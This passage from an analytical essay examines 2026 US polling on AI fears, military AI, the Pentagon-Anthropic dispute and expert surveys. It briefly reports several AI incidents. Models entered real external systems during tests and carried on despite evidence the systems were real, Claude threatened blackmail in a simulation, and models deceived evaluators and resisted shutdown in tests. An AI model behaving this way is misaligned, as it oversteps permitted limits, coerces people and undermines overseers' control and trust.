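In the published results of YouGov's 2026 survey, the question about the human race comes directly after one asking whom people trusted more to make decisions about deadly force. To that earlier question, 53% answered US military leaders, 3% AI systems used by the military, and 16% both equally. If respondents saw the questions in that order, they had just thought about a machine deciding whom to kill, yet the 45% result on the human race question was about the same as before. However, YouGov left 55 other questions out of the published results, and some of them may have come between these two.

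An older case suggests that trust in the armed forces can be fairly high even after a controversy over military AI. Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to pick out objects in surveillance footage, and Google announced at the start of June 2018 that it would not renew the contract. Zhang and Dafoe ran their survey that same month and found that Americans had about as much confidence in the military to develop AI as in university researchers.

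### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026 prompted the most polling. The Pentagon wanted to use AI tools for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let it use the company's models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. By 25 February the Pentagon was threatening the company. It then barred Anthropic's model and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could endanger national security.

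The two sides in this dispute disagreed about whether a company or a government should set the limits, and about whether a person must approve each killing. Nobody said that an AI system had escaped human control. The dispute is therefore a weak test of whether evidence of AI escaping human control frightens people, but a better test of whether weeks of prominent news about military AI make them more worried about AI in general.

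News can change opinion only if people notice it, and most Americans had barely noticed the dispute when the first poll took place. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults on 25 February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. According to Morning Consult's memo, *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute, and 12% had heard "a lot".

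Morning Consult polled 2,200 adults on 6–8 March for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for safeguards on AI. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026), which announces the results, mentions that ARI's president, Brad Carson, had joined other former officials in asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, so ARI had taken a side in the dispute. YouGov asked about the dispute on 6–9 March for the Economist. Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone on 19–23 March and reported the results in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

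| Pollster | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult for ITIF | Whether a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force | 79% yes |
| ARI | Whether decisions on lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment" | 75% agree, 11% disagree |
| ARI | Whether a human operator must approve lethal force by an AI-powered system | 72% support, 13% oppose |
| YouGov for the Economist | Whether companies may restrict how the military uses their AI tools | 44% yes; 25% say the military may use them as it wants |
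| Quinnipiac University | The military using AI to select military targets | 36% support, 51% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University | The military using AI in surveillance for security purposes | 45% support, 44% oppose |

Morning Consult's polls from before and after the ban on Anthropic's model show no rise in demand for human control. The share wanting it fell slightly, from 79% to 72% or 75%, but the polls worded their questions differently, so the fall means little. Demand was already so high that news could not have raised it much.

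Quinnipiac's 51% is lower than these figures, perhaps because its question leaves open whether a person approves the targets the AI selects. Someone who insists that a human make the final decision can still want software to draw up the list. Quinnipiac's question is the closest of these to the reported uses in Gaza and Iran, and a narrow majority of Americans opposed such a use when the strikes on Iran were recent news. Without answers to the same question from January, it is impossible to tell whether the strikes changed anyone's mind.

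### Headlines and full results

Some headlines overstate the poll results. ARI announced that three-quarters of Americans support limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Three-quarters did want human judgment over lethal force, and 76% were concerned that AI could enable unprecedented government surveillance. But only 57% supported limits on the government's use of AI surveillance tools, and 26% opposed them. When Morning Consult asked whether the military should have safeguards against both mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, 66% said yes. ARI's announcement also refers to "American voters", but its sample included all adults, and 22% of the sample were not voters.

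Most Americans say technology companies should be allowed to set limits on AI, according to the headline of ITIF's poll, in which 53% took that view and 29% said companies should have to give the military full access. In YouGov's poll, the companies' side led by 44% to 25%, short of a majority, but more people chose neither side. Among those who did choose, the share siding with the companies was almost the same in both polls, at 65% in ITIF's (53 ÷ 82) and 64% in YouGov's (44 ÷ 69).

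The ITIF memo also gives two different results on whether penalizing Anthropic was government overreach. In the text, 50% of people aware of the dispute call it overreach and 35% call it necessary for national security. In the list of key figures, the numbers are 47% and 29%. The memo does not specify whom the second pair covers, but it is probably all respondents, which would explain why both numbers are lower.

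### Party loyalty and worry about AI

Republicans and Democrats both supported human control of lethal force but were sharply divided over whether companies should be able to restrict military use of AI. In the ITIF poll, 81% of both Republicans and Democrats wanted a human to make the final decision on lethal force. In YouGov's poll, 64% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans thought companies should be able to restrict military use. Quinnipiac found that 56% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats supported using AI to select targets. The parties differed less on AI in general, with 78% of Republicans and 89% of Democrats at least somewhat concerned about it.

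Many people seem to have seen the dispute as political. The gap between the parties looks more like trust or distrust of a Republican administration and its armed forces than fear that machines were slipping out of human control. That fear should have divided the parties less, since a runaway machine would threaten supporters of both.

One result links views of the dispute to general views of AI. In YouGov's poll, people who expected AI to have negative effects on society sided with the companies over the military by 52% to 18%, while those who expected positive effects were divided, with 40% for the companies and 45% for the military. This may be because Democrats are more likely both to expect harm from AI and to oppose the Pentagon. If one view influenced the other, pessimism about AI is more likely to have shaped people's reaction to the dispute than the reverse, since people usually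 form their general views of AI first.

None of the published results from these four polls concerns an AI takeover. ARI released all ten of its questions, which cover lethal force, surveillance and Anthropic. The ITIF memo lists six worries about AI, from misinformation to errors in "high-stakes military situations", and between 53% and 56% of respondents were "very concerned" about each. The narrow range suggests that people were expressing general concern about AI and hardly distinguishing between weapons that fire by themselves and programs that monitor people online.

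The YouGov survey of 31 March to 2 April 2026 comes closest to measuring opinion after the dispute and the strikes on Iran. In it, 45% were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 43% the previous June. Each survey had about 1,100 respondents, so the true change could be anywhere from a fall of three or four points to a rise of seven or eight. The share expecting AI to affect society negatively went from 47% to 46%. So neither the dispute nor the strikes produced a big jump in fear of AI, though they could have produced a modest one.

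Two YouGov surveys taken a month apart are weak evidence that fear of AI rose, because their questions differed. Between 18 February and 1 March, 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and a month later 45% were concerned that AI would. Since AI is a technology, the first question should if anything have produced the higher number, but people may not think of anything frightening when no technology is named. The four-point difference is also within the range of chance.

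In YouGov's surveys, the share of Americans very concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making" because of AI rose from 47% in March 2025 to 57% in 2026. This was the largest increase among the ten concerns that can be compared. The share very concerned about more powerful surveillance states, the other subject of Anthropic's refusal, rose from 46% to 52%. Concern about deepfakes rose by five points, and concern about job losses fell by three.

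This is the best evidence in the polls that military news may have led to a broader worry about control. The increase in concern about oversight is unlikely to be due to chance, even though each respondent in 2026 rated only ten of fifteen concerns. But the surveys were a year apart, the question does not mention the military, and people also encounter automated decisions in hiring, insurance and customer service. If the dispute had caused the increase, weapons would probably be a particular worry, but only 44% were very concerned about AI creating harmful weapons, which ranked twelfth of the fifteen. Unease about AI's effect on jobs, a quite different subject, had also grown. In Quinnipiac's surveys, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

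### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the computer scientists Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz paid online workers to read passages about AI published in the New York Times between 1986 and 2016 and mark which hopes and fears each one expressed. Loss of control of AI and harmful military uses were separate categories, so a passage about a robot soldier could count towards one but not the other.

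The share of AI coverage expressing fear of losing control rose to more than three times its 1980s level. Fast and Horvitz list loss of control, ethics and the effect on jobs as concerns that had grown in recent years, but they don't list military uses. This is some evidence that journalists' interest in runaway AI grew for reasons other than military AI, though one newspaper's articles are a poor measure of public opinion. Coverage was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout the period.

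The study shows that fear of losing control of AI was spreading in print before armies had much AI to deploy. It ends years before the drones in Ukraine and the AI programs in Gaza, so it does not measure their effect on opinion.

### Nuclear power and the bomb

Nuclear power is the best-known case in which a weapon may have made people fear a civilian technology. Slovic's "Perception of Risk" attributes the public's deep anxieties about nuclear power partly to heavy unfavourable coverage and partly to a strong association with nuclear weapons. Most people first heard of atomic energy when a bomb destroyed Hiroshima, and a power station uses the same physical process. Similarly, people who first meet AI as a weapon might never fully trust it in an office.

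However, the historian Spencer Weart argues in *Nuclear Fear* (1988) that many of the images are older than the bomb. Stories of death rays and of scientists who destroy the world were already popular when physicists split the atom, much as films about rebellious machines came before modern AI. The timing also fits poorly with a simple version of the theory. In the mid-1970s, three decades after Hiroshima, more Americans supported building nuclear power stations than opposed it. Opinion turned after the accident at Three Mile Island, a civilian plant. The accident may have changed people's minds, with the bomb influencing what they imagined when the reactor failed.

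The comparison between nuclear technology and AI fails in several ways. The world learned of the atomic bomb in a single morning, whereas armies have adopted AI gradually and often in secret. Most people first encountered AI through a chatbot or a search engine rather than a weapon, and many now use it every week. People who use AI regularly can weigh frightening images of it against their own experience, while almost nobody has similar experience with a nuclear reactor.

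The type of harm also differs. People feared that a reactor would explode or spread radiation, as a bomb does. A drone strike kills people on somebody's orders, whereas in an AI takeover nobody's orders would count, so the strike is not a smaller example of the takeover. But the civilian and military sides of AI are closer than a reactor and a bomb in one respect. The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about a general-purpose model of the kind that office workers use. If such a model did something terrible in a war, the public would have good reason to wonder about the version on their own computers.

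### A survey that could settle the question

All the comparisons so far are between different groups of people questioned at different times. Questioning the same people before and after a deployment becomes known would be much better. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) shows how this works, although it contains no question about military AI or loss of control. The center, at the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed 1,330 US adults in February and March 2026, and 1,241 of them again in June and July.

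Over those four months, opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change that could be due to chance. So people can turn quickly against one aspect of AI without becoming gloomier about AI as a whole. Worry about military AI could likewise stay separate from views of AI as a whole.

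Surveying the same people twice also makes small changes easier to detect, because differences between people who are always worried and people who are always calm no longer add to the margin of error. For data centers, the margin was 3.6 points when the center tracked the same people and 4.9 points when it treated the two waves as separate samples. Getting the same improvement with separate samples would have taken almost twice as many interviews. If answers about a takeover varied as much as answers about data centers, a panel of this size would reliably detect a change of about five points.

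The center ran the first wave in two halves, each with about 660 people. According to its report on that wave, the first half ended on 1 March and the second began on 9 March. Comparing the halves could provide an unplanned test of whether the Pentagon dispute affected opinion. The published results do not separate them, but anyone with the data could. With so few people in each half, only a difference of about ten points would show up reliably.

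A proper study would have to begin before anyone knew which deployment would make the news. Every few months, researchers would ask a large panel how likely they think it is that humans will lose control of AI, worded so that no one could mistake it for a question about a single weapon. They would also ask about jobs, data centers and how capable AI is. After a major news report, they would ask who had heard of it and whether people believed the AI had acted on its own. Those answers would directly test the first two links of the causal claim.

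They would then compare the change in fear among people who had heard the report with the change among those who had not. This comparison needs a larger panel. If 44% had heard at least something, as with the Pentagon dispute in February, they could reliably detect a five-point difference between the two groups with a panel of about 5,000, but only a difference of about ten points or more with Annenberg's.

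People who follow the news would still differ from those who don't, because they also hear about new AI models and AI incidents. To deal with this, the researchers could randomly assign panel members to receive the report on the day it appears, a story about a civilian system with the same abilities, or nothing. If fear of losing control rose more after the military report than after the civilian story, and was still higher months later, military deployment would be the likely cause.

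## How warnings, capability claims and AI incidents have affected opinion

A panel study of this kind would need the civilian story to test a rival explanation, that people fear what they hear AI can do or see it do, regardless of who is using it. If so, a program that hacks into computers might frighten them as much as an armed drone.

Expert warnings, capability claims and AI incidents are three kinds of news that could produce this fear, and people often confuse them. Experts who give warnings predict that AI could do great harm, and they may have no product to sell. Warnings and claims can be mistaken or insincere, whereas an incident has actually happened, although the public usually has to rely on someone's account of it.

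An announcement can be both a warning and a capability claim. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a voter survey by the advocacy group AIPI, mentions that Anthropic restricted a release in April 2026. A company that holds back a product as too dangerous is giving a warning, but it is also telling customers how powerful the product is.

### Human-like language and written warnings

Companies and journalists often describe AI in human terms, and critics suspect that this gives people an exaggerated idea of it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this. Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited 900 Americans without computer science training through Prolific, of whom 815 passed a reading test. Each participant answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles.

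The researchers randomly gave each person one of five sets of articles. Four sets were neutral explanations, two about large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and two about recommendation systems, which suggest films or purchases. For each subject, one set described the systems in human terms and the other avoided doing so. For example, some participants read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

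The fifth set consisted of warnings, including part of a paper on catastrophic risks from AI and a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who left Google and spoke about the technology's dangers. It also included a report by Anthropic on a simulation in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive.

In one experiment, describing AI in human-like language made no detectable difference to people's fear of losing control of it. The answers were about seven times more likely if the wording had no effect than if it had some effect (a Bayes factor of about seven). Companies' use of verbs such as "think" and "decide" therefore does not seem to frighten people by itself in one sitting, but years of such language could still have an effect that the experiment would miss.

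The warnings changed readers' opinions. On a five-point scale, their view of AI's impact on society fell by 0.40 points and their confidence in safety testing by 0.32, while both rose slightly in the other four groups. Hou and colleagues call the warnings' effect on worry about losing control inconclusive. The table shows average agreement with statements about losing control, with higher numbers meaning more worry.

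| Articles | Before reading | After reading | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 3.17 | 2.88 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain wording | 3.23 | 2.81 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 3.19 | 2.44 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 3.18 | 2.49 | −0.69 |
| Warnings | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 |

Agreement fell in every group, probably because the second set of statements was harder to accept, not because reading calmed people down. The researchers had changed the statements to avoid repetition. One of the earlier statements was that AI systems can influence people's opinions, while a later one was that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. The researchers tested whether the change among readers of the warnings differed from zero, which shows little when the statements have changed. Comparing the groups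 is more informative, because all five answered the same statements in the same order.

On that comparison, the warnings do seem to have made people more worried. Agreement fell by 0.14 points among people who read them and by about 0.35 among people who read the neutral articles on language models, a difference of about 0.2. The margin of error, roughly calculated from the published significance tests, is just under 0.2, so the effect is probably real but could be tiny. The reading test removed 63 of the 400 people who read about language models and only 3 of the 100 who read the warnings, which may have made the groups slightly less alike.

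There was a larger difference between the two neutral subjects, which the researchers did not analyse. Agreement fell by about 0.35 points among people who read about language models and by 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. The language-model articles included an OpenAI press release about a model whose answers on hard tests were comparable to those of PhD students. This result comes closer than any other in the experiment to showing that capability claims make people fear a loss of control. However, people who had just read about film recommendations may have had such a program in mind when they answered questions about "AI systems", and few would expect it to resist being turned off. The articles may therefore have changed which kind of AI people pictured without changing how much they feared any particular kind.

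The warnings also mixed several kinds of news. Hinton's statements were an expert warning, while Anthropic's report described how the company's own product had behaved in a test. The experiment cannot show which of them changed people's opinions. Together, though, they were much stronger than the longer descriptions in the Clearer Thinking survey, which had no detectable effect, and that may be why they had one.

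### A talk at Harvard

A spoken warning had a similar effect on a much less typical audience. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book co-written with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then the physicist Greg Kestin asked questions and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 who completed a survey both before and after the event.

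Their main question was closer to AI takeover than those in most polls. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer.

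The change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject. The average estimate rose by 12 points among the 15 who had heard a little, none of whom lowered theirs. It rose by 10 points among those with moderate knowledge and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

The study's design makes it hard to tell how much of the rise was due to persuasion. There was no control group, such as a similar audience at a talk on another subject. People who answer the same question twice in about an hour, with the speaker in the room, may feel they should have moved toward the speaker's view, even in an anonymous poll. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers. Respondents reported their earlier knowledge only after the talk, when those who had changed their minds may have concluded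 that they had known little. Neither this study nor the one by Hou and colleagues measured whether the effects lasted.

The audience was also unusually concerned about AI risk. Before the talk began, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to Kestin and Soares, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement in a July 2023 poll. The size of the rise is therefore weak evidence about the general public.

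The difference between newcomers and experts is more useful because real persuasion would produce it. An argument should have the most effect on people who have not heard it before. If that is also true of the public, fear should rise sharply when warnings first become widely known and rise less afterwards, even if the warnings become more urgent.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed or confirmed that their models had entered real external computer systems during tests. In Anthropic's cases, the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake had left the models connected to the internet. The models continued their tasks despite evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic judged this behaviour reckless and found no attempt by the models to hide it.

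These incidents are a better test of the rival explanation than any speech or press release. They involved general-purpose models that had actually acted outside their permitted bounds, with no military involvement. If fear of losing control follows what AI does, it should have risen that autumn.

The news reached general readers, though it is unclear how many noticed. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*, an August article on a Pew Research Center survey, mentions AI "escaping testing and wreaking havoc" in passing, but reports that people's main fear was still losing jobs. Quinnipiac University introduced its September poll by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents".

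New warnings came before anyone could measure the effect of the incidents alone. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives" (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Dario Amodei then called in an essay for the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing AI development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. Five national polls appeared within about three weeks of the resignation, so any rise in fear they found could be due to the incidents, the resignation, the essay or all three.

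### The polls of September 2026

In the Quinnipiac University poll, published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

When the same poll asked respondents which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The 73% therefore probably includes many people who were thinking mainly of human misuse, which is not a loss of control over AI. Many respondents in the four-country survey by Bode and colleagues also worried about people misusing AI in war. But the 33% leaves out anyone who fears AI agents and worries even more about people. The full share seems to be more than half, since most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will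 AI harm humans?* (2026).

Reports of a Politico poll from the same month differ slightly on the share of Americans who see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gives 63%, and Landymore's article gives "about two thirds". Anadolu's *Anket* reports that a third of respondents called the risk moderate, 20% seriously high and 17% almost certain, which adds up to about 70%. All three totals are majorities, but in Anadolu's breakdown the largest of the three groups called the risk only moderate.

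In an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

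The AP-NORC result contrasts with Gallup's finding that support for autonomous weapons rose when other nations had them first. In general, Americans do not seem to care more about competition than about control. However, AP-NORC respondents could rate every goal as important, so they never had to give up some control to stay ahead of China. Gallup's question about weapons came closer to forcing that choice.

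The polls show that Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but they differ on how many want it to stop. In Politico's poll, 48% thought AI was already advanced enough and companies should pause development. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who choose a pause when the main alternative is to continue development would probably accept a slowdown.

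### Comparisons with earlier years

Pollsters had asked few of these questions before, but Quinnipiac asked in both March and September 2026 whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm was 55% in March and 53% in September. If the two samples were about the same size, the true change could be anything from a fall of seven points to a rise of three. The incidents and warnings therefore did not make Americans much more pessimistic about AI in their own lives.

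That result does not rule out a rise in fear of losing control. A model breaking into a distant company's network has little to do with most people's daily lives, so a person could find it alarming without changing their answer. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the March figure was already 11 points higher than in April 2025. By this measure, most of the recent decline in opinion of AI came before companies disclosed the incidents.

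The longest series comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which asks whether people feel more excited or more concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life.

| Date of survey | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |
| June 2026 | 52% |

Almost all of the increase happened in about eight months. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two weeks before the December 2022 survey, and over the following months millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time while well-known researchers issued public warnings. This timing is consistent with the idea that people's fear of AI depends on what they hear about it and what they see it do, but it does not show whether the chatbots or the warnings mattered more.

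Concern then stayed flat for three years, which is hard to explain simply. Between 2023 and 2026, AI became far more capable, companies kept announcing these advances, and armies used AI in Gaza and Ukraine. If more news about either AI's capabilities or its military use meant more concern, the figure should have kept rising. YouGov's series on AI ending the human race is no easier to explain, since concern fell until late 2024 while the models improved.

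Two things could explain the flat line. Pew's question offers only three answers, so someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is frightened in 2026 would give the same answer both times. The public may also behave like the Harvard audience. People who had not thought about the dangers changed their minds when they first heard about them, and later warnings had fewer newcomers to persuade.

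Pew's latest survey also ended on 28 June, before most of the disclosures. The clearest sign of a rise after the summer is YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reports on a poll taken for the Economist on 18–21 September. If concern about AI's risks did rise quickly while answers to Quinnipiac's question on daily life barely changed, worry about AI's dangers to the world may have grown more than people's worry about its effect on themselves.

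Stable overall opinion can also hide opposite shifts among groups. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest barely changed between late 2024 and August 2026, when it was 46%. Over the same period, it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

Fear of AI seems to have become more partisan too. In a YouGov poll from August 2023, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023). By September 2026, Democrats were more worried than Republicans on every comparable question. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. In YouGov's poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very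 serious.

Politics probably explains this split better than incidents or capability claims do, because supporters of both parties read about the same models. President Trump has opposed slowing AI development, and many voters adopt their party's position on an issue. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic divided the parties in the same way. When fear of AI rises or falls by a few points, some of the change may therefore reflect party politics rather than developments in AI or its military use.

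### How wording changes the result

In April 2026, YouGov found that 45% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. In September, Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned that it could threaten human survival. The gap is weak evidence that fear rose sharply over the summer, because the wording of the two questions differs in important ways.

In a survey of 3,008 registered voters around the beginning of June, only 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

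| What people agreed with | Source and date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, April 2023 | 46% |
| AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | WIOD, August 2023 | 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, March–April 2026 | 45% |
| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | Jain, May–June 2026 | 27% |
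| Concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 73% |

Wording alone could explain the whole apparent rise of 28 points between spring and September 2026. The two results from 2023 are only about four months apart, yet the "could someday" wording produced a share about 30 points higher than the question about concern that AI "will" end the human race.

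The comparison is not exact, because the August 2023 figures measure what registered voters believe, while the others from YouGov measure how worried all adults are. The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed, also came out between the two polls. A gap of this size could easily hide a real increase of several points in 2026. The only way to find it would be to repeat the YouGov question in its original form.

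The word "control" is just as ambiguous. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports that 79% of voters were confident that they controlled technology and 20% felt that technology controlled them, the same as in an earlier poll. This is one of the few questions about control that pollsters have asked more than once, and it shows no increase in fear. But people were probably thinking of their own phones and apps, and they could feel in control of those while doubting that anybody controls the most advanced AI.

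Jain also found that only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and that 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI. The article's headline, that these voters "don't care", goes too far, since people may rank rent or healthcare higher because they expect politicians can do something about them. Still, the finding suggests that some people who give pollsters alarming answers about AI do not hold those views strongly. Deployments, incidents or different poll wording could change such answers quite easily.

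### The argument that industry hype causes the fear

Some sceptics think that AI companies have created the fear themselves. They argue that companies profit when investors and customers believe their products are immensely powerful, and that nothing makes a product sound more powerful than a warning that it might end humanity. They see these warnings as advertising that journalists repeat and the public believes.

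Several researchers hold parts of this view. Hou and colleagues cite Rainer Rehak, who argues that misleading metaphors cause people to overestimate AI, and Adriana Placani, whose article on human-like language has "hype and fallacy" in its title. They also cite the linguist Emily Bender on calling a model's false statements "hallucinations", which may suggest that the model perceives things. According to Landymore's account of the Politico poll, 26% of Americans agree with the blunter accusation that company leaders warn of extinction as a marketing stunt. Landymore calls such sceptics "a loud minority".

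AI companies often publish warnings and capability claims in the same document, and a reader who believes one has reason to believe the other. Companies may well benefit from being feared, since the nine-country survey found that people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI.

One objection is that Americans distrust the people who are supposed to have persuaded them, so a sales pitch should not easily fool them. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% thought AI companies and developers were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power.

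People who distrust AI companies may still believe their leaders' warnings that the technology is dangerous, because a warning can be convincing when it goes against the speaker's own interests. People who distrust a carmaker, for example, still believe it when it recalls a car for faulty brakes. The disagreement is over whether the AI warnings do go against the companies' interests, which sceptics deny.

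Public opinion suggests that if the warnings were meant as marketing, they have backfired. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and about half of those in the Politico poll wanted a pause. Large companies could still benefit from regulation, because they can afford to comply with safety rules that would ruin their smaller rivals. But that is a poor explanation for Amodei's call to slow development, which would hold back Anthropic as well.

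In the experiments, human-like wording, which critics see as one of the main ways AI is hyped, had no detectable effect on fear of losing control. The content of the warnings did change people's views, and some of it came from Anthropic, so AI companies' warnings may still have added to public fear. The Harvard talk is weak evidence that people respond to a warning from someone who sells no AI, although Soares did have a book to promote.

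In late 2024, 49% of Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all Americans, according to MarketingProfs. If hype mainly worked on people who know little about AI, the first figure should be the lower one. However, only 14% of Americans said they knew a great deal about AI in March 2026, according to trend tables from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). They may also overrate their knowledge, or have spent more time than others reading what AI companies publish. A YouGov survey from early 2026 suggests that people who have worked in the technology industry are about as worried as everyone else: 43% of them were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans.

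Incidents are the hardest evidence for sceptics to explain because they are things a model has actually done. A company can exaggerate what its model might do one day, but when a model enters someone else's network, the network's owner can look for traces of it. Sceptics can still point out that the public heard about many of the incidents from the companies, and that admitting to a break-in also advertises a model's skill at hacking. But such an admission invites lawsuits and investigations, and a company that only wanted to show off could publish a test score instead.

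Hype could explain how people interpret an incident, though not the incident itself. The models that entered outside systems were pursuing tasks people had given them. Someone who has read for years about machines escaping will probably see this as an escape, while someone who thinks of AI as ordinary software will see a badly configured test. The polls cannot show how many Americans belong to each group.

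The incidents may also change how people see military AI. AIPI's report summarizes the case for stricter rules, whose supporters point out that models have already deceived evaluators and resisted shutdown in controlled tests. They argue that failures which are manageable today would become intolerable in systems entrusted with critical infrastructure or defence. Someone who accepts this argument could become more afraid of military deployments because of a test in a civilian laboratory.

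## What national-security experts and AI researchers fear

National-security experts know more than the public about how armies use AI, and AI researchers know more about what the models can do. If military deployment makes people fear a general loss of control, we would expect national-security experts to share that fear and give military reasons for it. Researchers should share it too if it comes from what AI can do, but their reasons would have little to do with armies.

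The fullest evidence on officials comes from *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 practitioners and experts answered more than 70 questions. Of them, 87% had served in the US government, for a median of ten years, and nearly half of those who had served had worked at the Department of Defense. The group included former under secretaries and retired generals.

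These 111 people are not a representative sample of the national-security profession. IST invited 350 people through its own networks and on other participants' suggestions, and offered $150 to those who finished, which about a third did. All were based in the United States, 93% had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% worked on AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. An officer who rarely thinks about AI might answer quite differently. In a foreword, IST's head Philip Reiner and the retired general Jack Shanahan write that the sample size was meant to keep the group from being "overly biased in either direction", but a larger sample only reduces chance error and doesn't correct for bias in who was invited.

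The Future of Life Institute, which paid for the survey, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A catastrophic loss of control was among the survey's planned topics from the beginning, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025). These facts are a reason to look closely at the survey's questions, though they don't make the answers wrong.

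### The chance of losing control

The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, and 87% gave at least a 10% chance. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Answers clustered towards the low and high ends, so the median falls between two groups, and not many respondents held a view close to it.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not print the questionnaire, and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has described this question in two ways. The report's chart gives it as "the probability that AI operates outside human control within 10 years". IST's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), describes AI operating "beyond human control with no way to regain it". An agent that escapes from a test and operates freely for a weekend would fit the first description but not the second, which comes close to describing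 a takeover.

Other answers suggest that most respondents had something milder than a takeover in mind. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of AI-driven extinction within 50 years below 1%. If nearly everyone answered both questions, more than half of respondents saw at least a one-in-ten chance of losing control within a decade but less than a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe that deadly before 2050. They may have imagined AI briefly escaping control, or people slowly losing influence without anybody dying.

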